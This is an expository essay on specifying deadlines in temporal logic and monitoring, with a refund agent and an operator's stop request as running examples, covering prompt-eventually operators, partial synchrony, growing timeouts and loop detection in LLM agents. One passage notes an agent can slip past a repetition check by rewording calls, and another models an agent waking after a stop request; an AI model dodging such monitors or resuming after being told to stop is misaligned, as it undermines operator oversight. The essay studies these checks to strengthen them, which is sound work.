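Within a single run, an unspecified limit adds nothing to a one-off requirement such as "the agent eventually sends a confirmation". If the confirmation arrives at step 212, then 212 can serve as the limit for that run. *From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, therefore adds an operator called "prompt eventually" to temporal logic. A system satisfies a formula containing this operator only if a single limit k works for all the system's runs.

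| Agent's behaviour | Eventually | Some limit in each run | One limit for all runs | Within 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits of 1, 2, 3 steps and so on | yes | no | no | no |
| Each run picks any whole number at the start, and all its waits last that long | yes | yes | no | no |
| Waits of up to 500 steps | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Waits of up to 40 steps | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Kupferman and colleagues give a method for checking the third of these requirements, one limit for all runs, on a finite model. The checker colours each step of a run green or red and can change colour at any time. It replaces the requirement of a prompt confirmation with a rule that requires confirmation no later than the second change of colour after the refund. It then looks for a run that breaks this rule and revisits some state within every stretch of a single colour. Repeating those loops can make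 the stretches arbitrarily long, so the wait can exceed any k. If the checker finds no such run, a common limit exists.

Checking a requirement whose deadline is left open is no harder in the worst case than ordinary model checking. In an earlier logic by Alur and co-authors, variables replace the deadlines, and one can also find which values make the formula true. A shop with a reliable model of its refund process could use this logic to find the shortest deadline the process can meet.

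### When a finite system has a limit anyway

A finite system that always confirms its refunds has a limit on the wait even if nobody set one. It confirms each refund within as many steps as it has states, because a longer wait would contain a loop that the system could repeat forever without confirming the refund.

That argument fails if the designer rules out some loops as unrealistic. For example, assuming that every email outage ends doesn't limit how long one lasts. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) describes the same difficulty for processes that share a scheduler. If the scheduler can delay a process without limit, the process in general can't guarantee a prompt response, so the paper assumes a limit on those delays.

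The argument also requires that a single state can show that the awaited event has happened. An operator who asks an agent to stop may want it to rest permanently, which no single state shows. Suppose the agent rests after the request, may wake once at any later time to finish a forgotten job, and then rests forever. Every run ends in permanent rest, but no deadline of k steps holds for every run, because the agent may wake after more than k steps. This example can be built with three states and follows one by Kupferman and colleagues.

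Even where a limit exists, it can be far too large to serve as a deadline. Kupferman and colleagues show that short formulas can force a system to count through every value of a binary counter before it responds. A 40-bit counter takes about a trillion steps.

The argument doesn't help with an agent that runs on a language model. The agent's state includes the transcript, so it has far too many states for a useful limit. More importantly, the argument applies only to systems in which every run eventually confirms. If the model always has some chance of doing something other than confirming, a run that never confirms is possible, even if its probability is zero. The argument can apply to the software around the agent, such as a retry handler with a dozen states.

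### Timeouts that grow

Engineers of distributed systems often assume that messages arrive within some time limit without knowing what it is. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied this assumption, called partial synchrony, in 1988. In one version, the limit always holds but nobody knows its value. In another, the value is known but the limit holds only after some unknown moment.

Assuming that delays have some unknown limit makes some problems solvable, even though the assumption can't be checked from a log. Suppose several copies of the refund agent must agree on which of them sends the confirmation. If any copy may be arbitrarily slow and one may crash, no protocol without random choices can guarantee agreement, because the others can't distinguish a crashed copy from a slow one. Alur and Henzinger prove that if an unknown limit exists, the copies can agree however many of them crash. They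 also prove that finitary fairness is equivalent to assuming an unknown limit on delays.

A monitor can work with an unknown limit by lengthening its timeout after each false alarm. Suppose it starts at 30 seconds and doubles the timeout whenever a confirmation arrives after the alarm. If healthy confirmations never take more than 1,000 seconds and refunds don't overlap, there can be at most six false alarms, at timeouts from 30 to 960 seconds. The next timeout is 1,920 seconds, which no healthy confirmation exceeds. Adding 30 seconds each time would allow up to 33 false alarms but raise the timeout to at most 1,020 seconds. With either rule, the monitor reports every hang, because its timeout is always finite.

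The operator can never tell from the log whether the last false alarm has already happened, because even after a quiet year the next healthy confirmation may be slower than any before it. Iosti and Kuperberg's *Eventually Safe Languages* studies requirements of this type, in which a safety rule has to hold from some unknown moment on. One of its examples is a system that must eventually start interacting with others and then answer their requests within a fixed time. Any finite record could end before the rule has to hold, so these requirements are liveness properties.

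The method also depends on waits having an upper limit, and the Pareto waits used earlier to compare deadlines have none. If the shop starts at 72 seconds and doubles the timeout after each false alarm, it will have its fifth false alarm after about 10,000 refunds on average. The timeout will then be 38 minutes, so a hang will go unnoticed for that long. To prevent this, the shop has to set a maximum timeout, which is again a fixed deadline.

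### Deadlines on progress

A shop may not know how long a job should take but may be able to tell whether the job is making progress. The idea of measuring progress comes from proofs that programs terminate. These proofs usually use a ranking function, which assigns each state of a program a whole number that falls at every step and never goes below zero. If the number starts at 12, it can fall at most 12 times, so the program must end.

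*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses language models to propose such functions and a separate check to test them. A function must have a lower limit as well as decrease. One candidate in the paper, the pair (−y, x − 2), doesn't prove that its program ends because its components can fall below zero.

A progress deadline is less demanding. The measure must reach a new low at least once every k steps, but it may stay level in between. Any stretch of k steps without a new low is a violation that later events can't repair, so the requirement is a safety property. If the measure starts at m, the job ends within m × k steps.

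Suppose the 40-minute database migration from the earlier example has 40 batches left, and each must finish within two minutes of the one before. If the third batch hangs, the monitor reports it two minutes after the second finished. A single deadline of 80 minutes would set the same limit on the total time, but it would reveal the hang more than an hour later. The two-minute limit also works for a migration of any size. The rule must require the number of batches left to reach a new low every two minutes, because if any change were enough, a count that alternated between 5 and 4 would satisfy it forever.

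Developers of agents use a rougher version, usually called loop detection, which checks whether the agent is doing anything new. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a 2026 paper, describes one such check. The software computes a short code from each tool call's name and arguments and compares it with the codes of the 20 most recent calls. The paper reports that this catches a loop within three repetitions, well before a cap on the number of iterations would.

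Detecting a loop doesn't always end it. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses open-source language models to run genetic sequencing analyses. When the model repeats a tool call, the software sends it a message asking for a summary. The software sent this message 14 times across the recorded sessions, and the loop ended in 12 of those cases. The other two loops continued until they reached the cap on calls. In a test with simulated models, the message ended the loop of a model programmed to respond to it and had no effect on one programmed to ignore it.

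Software that doesn't measure progress has to infer from the model's behaviour whether a run is over. According to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the agent framework OpenHands marks a run as finished when the model replies with text and no tool call, although it has a separate status for runs that are stuck. OpenHands would therefore mark a refund agent's run as finished if the agent wrote "I will send the confirmation now" without calling the email tool.

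A measure of progress can also fail to guarantee that a loop ends. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) presents a loop that revises a draft and can stop early based on signals from the drafts. The paper proves only that the loop ends by its cap on rounds. It drops an earlier claim that the process must converge and measures how often it does. Nothing forces the measure of progress to decrease, as a termination proof would require.

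The greatest weakness is that an agent may change the measure without advancing the job. A check for identical calls misses an agent that asks the same question with one word changed each time. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because models often vary their wording. The check also raises false alarms when repetition is correct, such as when an agent asks the payment service every ten seconds whether a slow transfer has gone through.

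*AgentLoop* (2026) suggests better questions, such as whether another round would add new supported evidence or only repeat a stable result. But an agent can gather new evidence indefinitely by reading one more page of the shop's records at every step, so steady progress on this measure doesn't imply that the agent will ever send the confirmation.

A reliable measure of progress comes from records the agent can't alter, has a fixed end point and never rises during the job. For the stop requirement, the operator can count the processes, tool calls and sub-tasks still running after a stop request. If the software refuses all new work, that count can only fall, and the operator can require it to fall at least once a minute until it reaches zero. This approach suits the refund requirement less well, because sending a confirmation takes few stages and there is little to count.

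### Deadlines that most responses must meet

The shop can also keep a number but allow exceptions, for example by requiring 98% of confirmations within two seconds. Like a limit on the average wait, this requirement can't be refuted by any finite record of an endless run. It becomes a safety property if the shop applies it to each block of 1,000 refunds, because the 21st late confirmation in a block is then a breach. However, an agent whose confirmations each have a 2% chance of being late will breach this rule in about 44% of blocks. If the shop raises an alarm only at the 30th late confirmation, the same agent will trigger it in about 2% of blocks. A soft deadline like this also doesn't limit how late the exceptions may be. An agent that never confirms 1% of its refunds can comply forever, so the shop still needs a hard deadline to catch hangs.

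### Is an unlimited wait worth specifying?

People who use a system always care how long it takes, but defenders of "eventually" say it lets a designer reason about a system without knowing its speed. *Finitary Winning in omega-Regular Games* lists robustness and simplicity as the strengths of "eventually". If the developers split one step into three, a proof that a confirmation eventually follows every refund remains valid, but a proof that it follows within a fixed number of steps may not. The "eventually" proof also doesn't depend on how fast the computer or the language model is, as long as the model's possible actions stay the same.

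Such a proof is also often easier, because it only has to show that the system keeps moving towards a confirmation, without adding up the time each part takes. It can reveal a serious design error, such as two components that wait for each other forever, before anyone has measured any timings.

Critics answer that a requirement with no time limit guarantees nothing. When engineers say that every program on a computer makes progress, they mean within some reasonable time, even if they don't know the exact figure. Real computers have finitely many states, so infinite sequences add complications that correspond to nothing in the machine. They add that leaving out the time limit hides the hard part of the design, which is how long things take when memory or processor time runs short.

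Heim and Dimitrova, in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, give an example that supports the critics. A program builds a controller for the front door of an office from two requirements. The door must be locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and it must eventually open if there is a fire. If a fire starts at night, the controller opens the door in the morning, which satisfies both requirements as written.

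The critics are right about any requirement that a person relies on directly. Finitary fairness doesn't meet their objection, because knowing that an unstated limit exists doesn't help someone trapped behind the door. The defenders have the better case during design, when nobody knows the timings yet and the team is checking whether a response could fail to come at all. Their approach becomes dangerous if the team then treats the proof as the finished requirement and never adds a deadline.

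For the refund agent, the team can use "eventually" to verify the retry and fallback software, checking that every path through it leads to a confirmation. That software may have only a few dozen states, so the check is practical. Before the agent goes live, each path also needs a time limit, and the total must not exceed the wait the shop has promised its customers.
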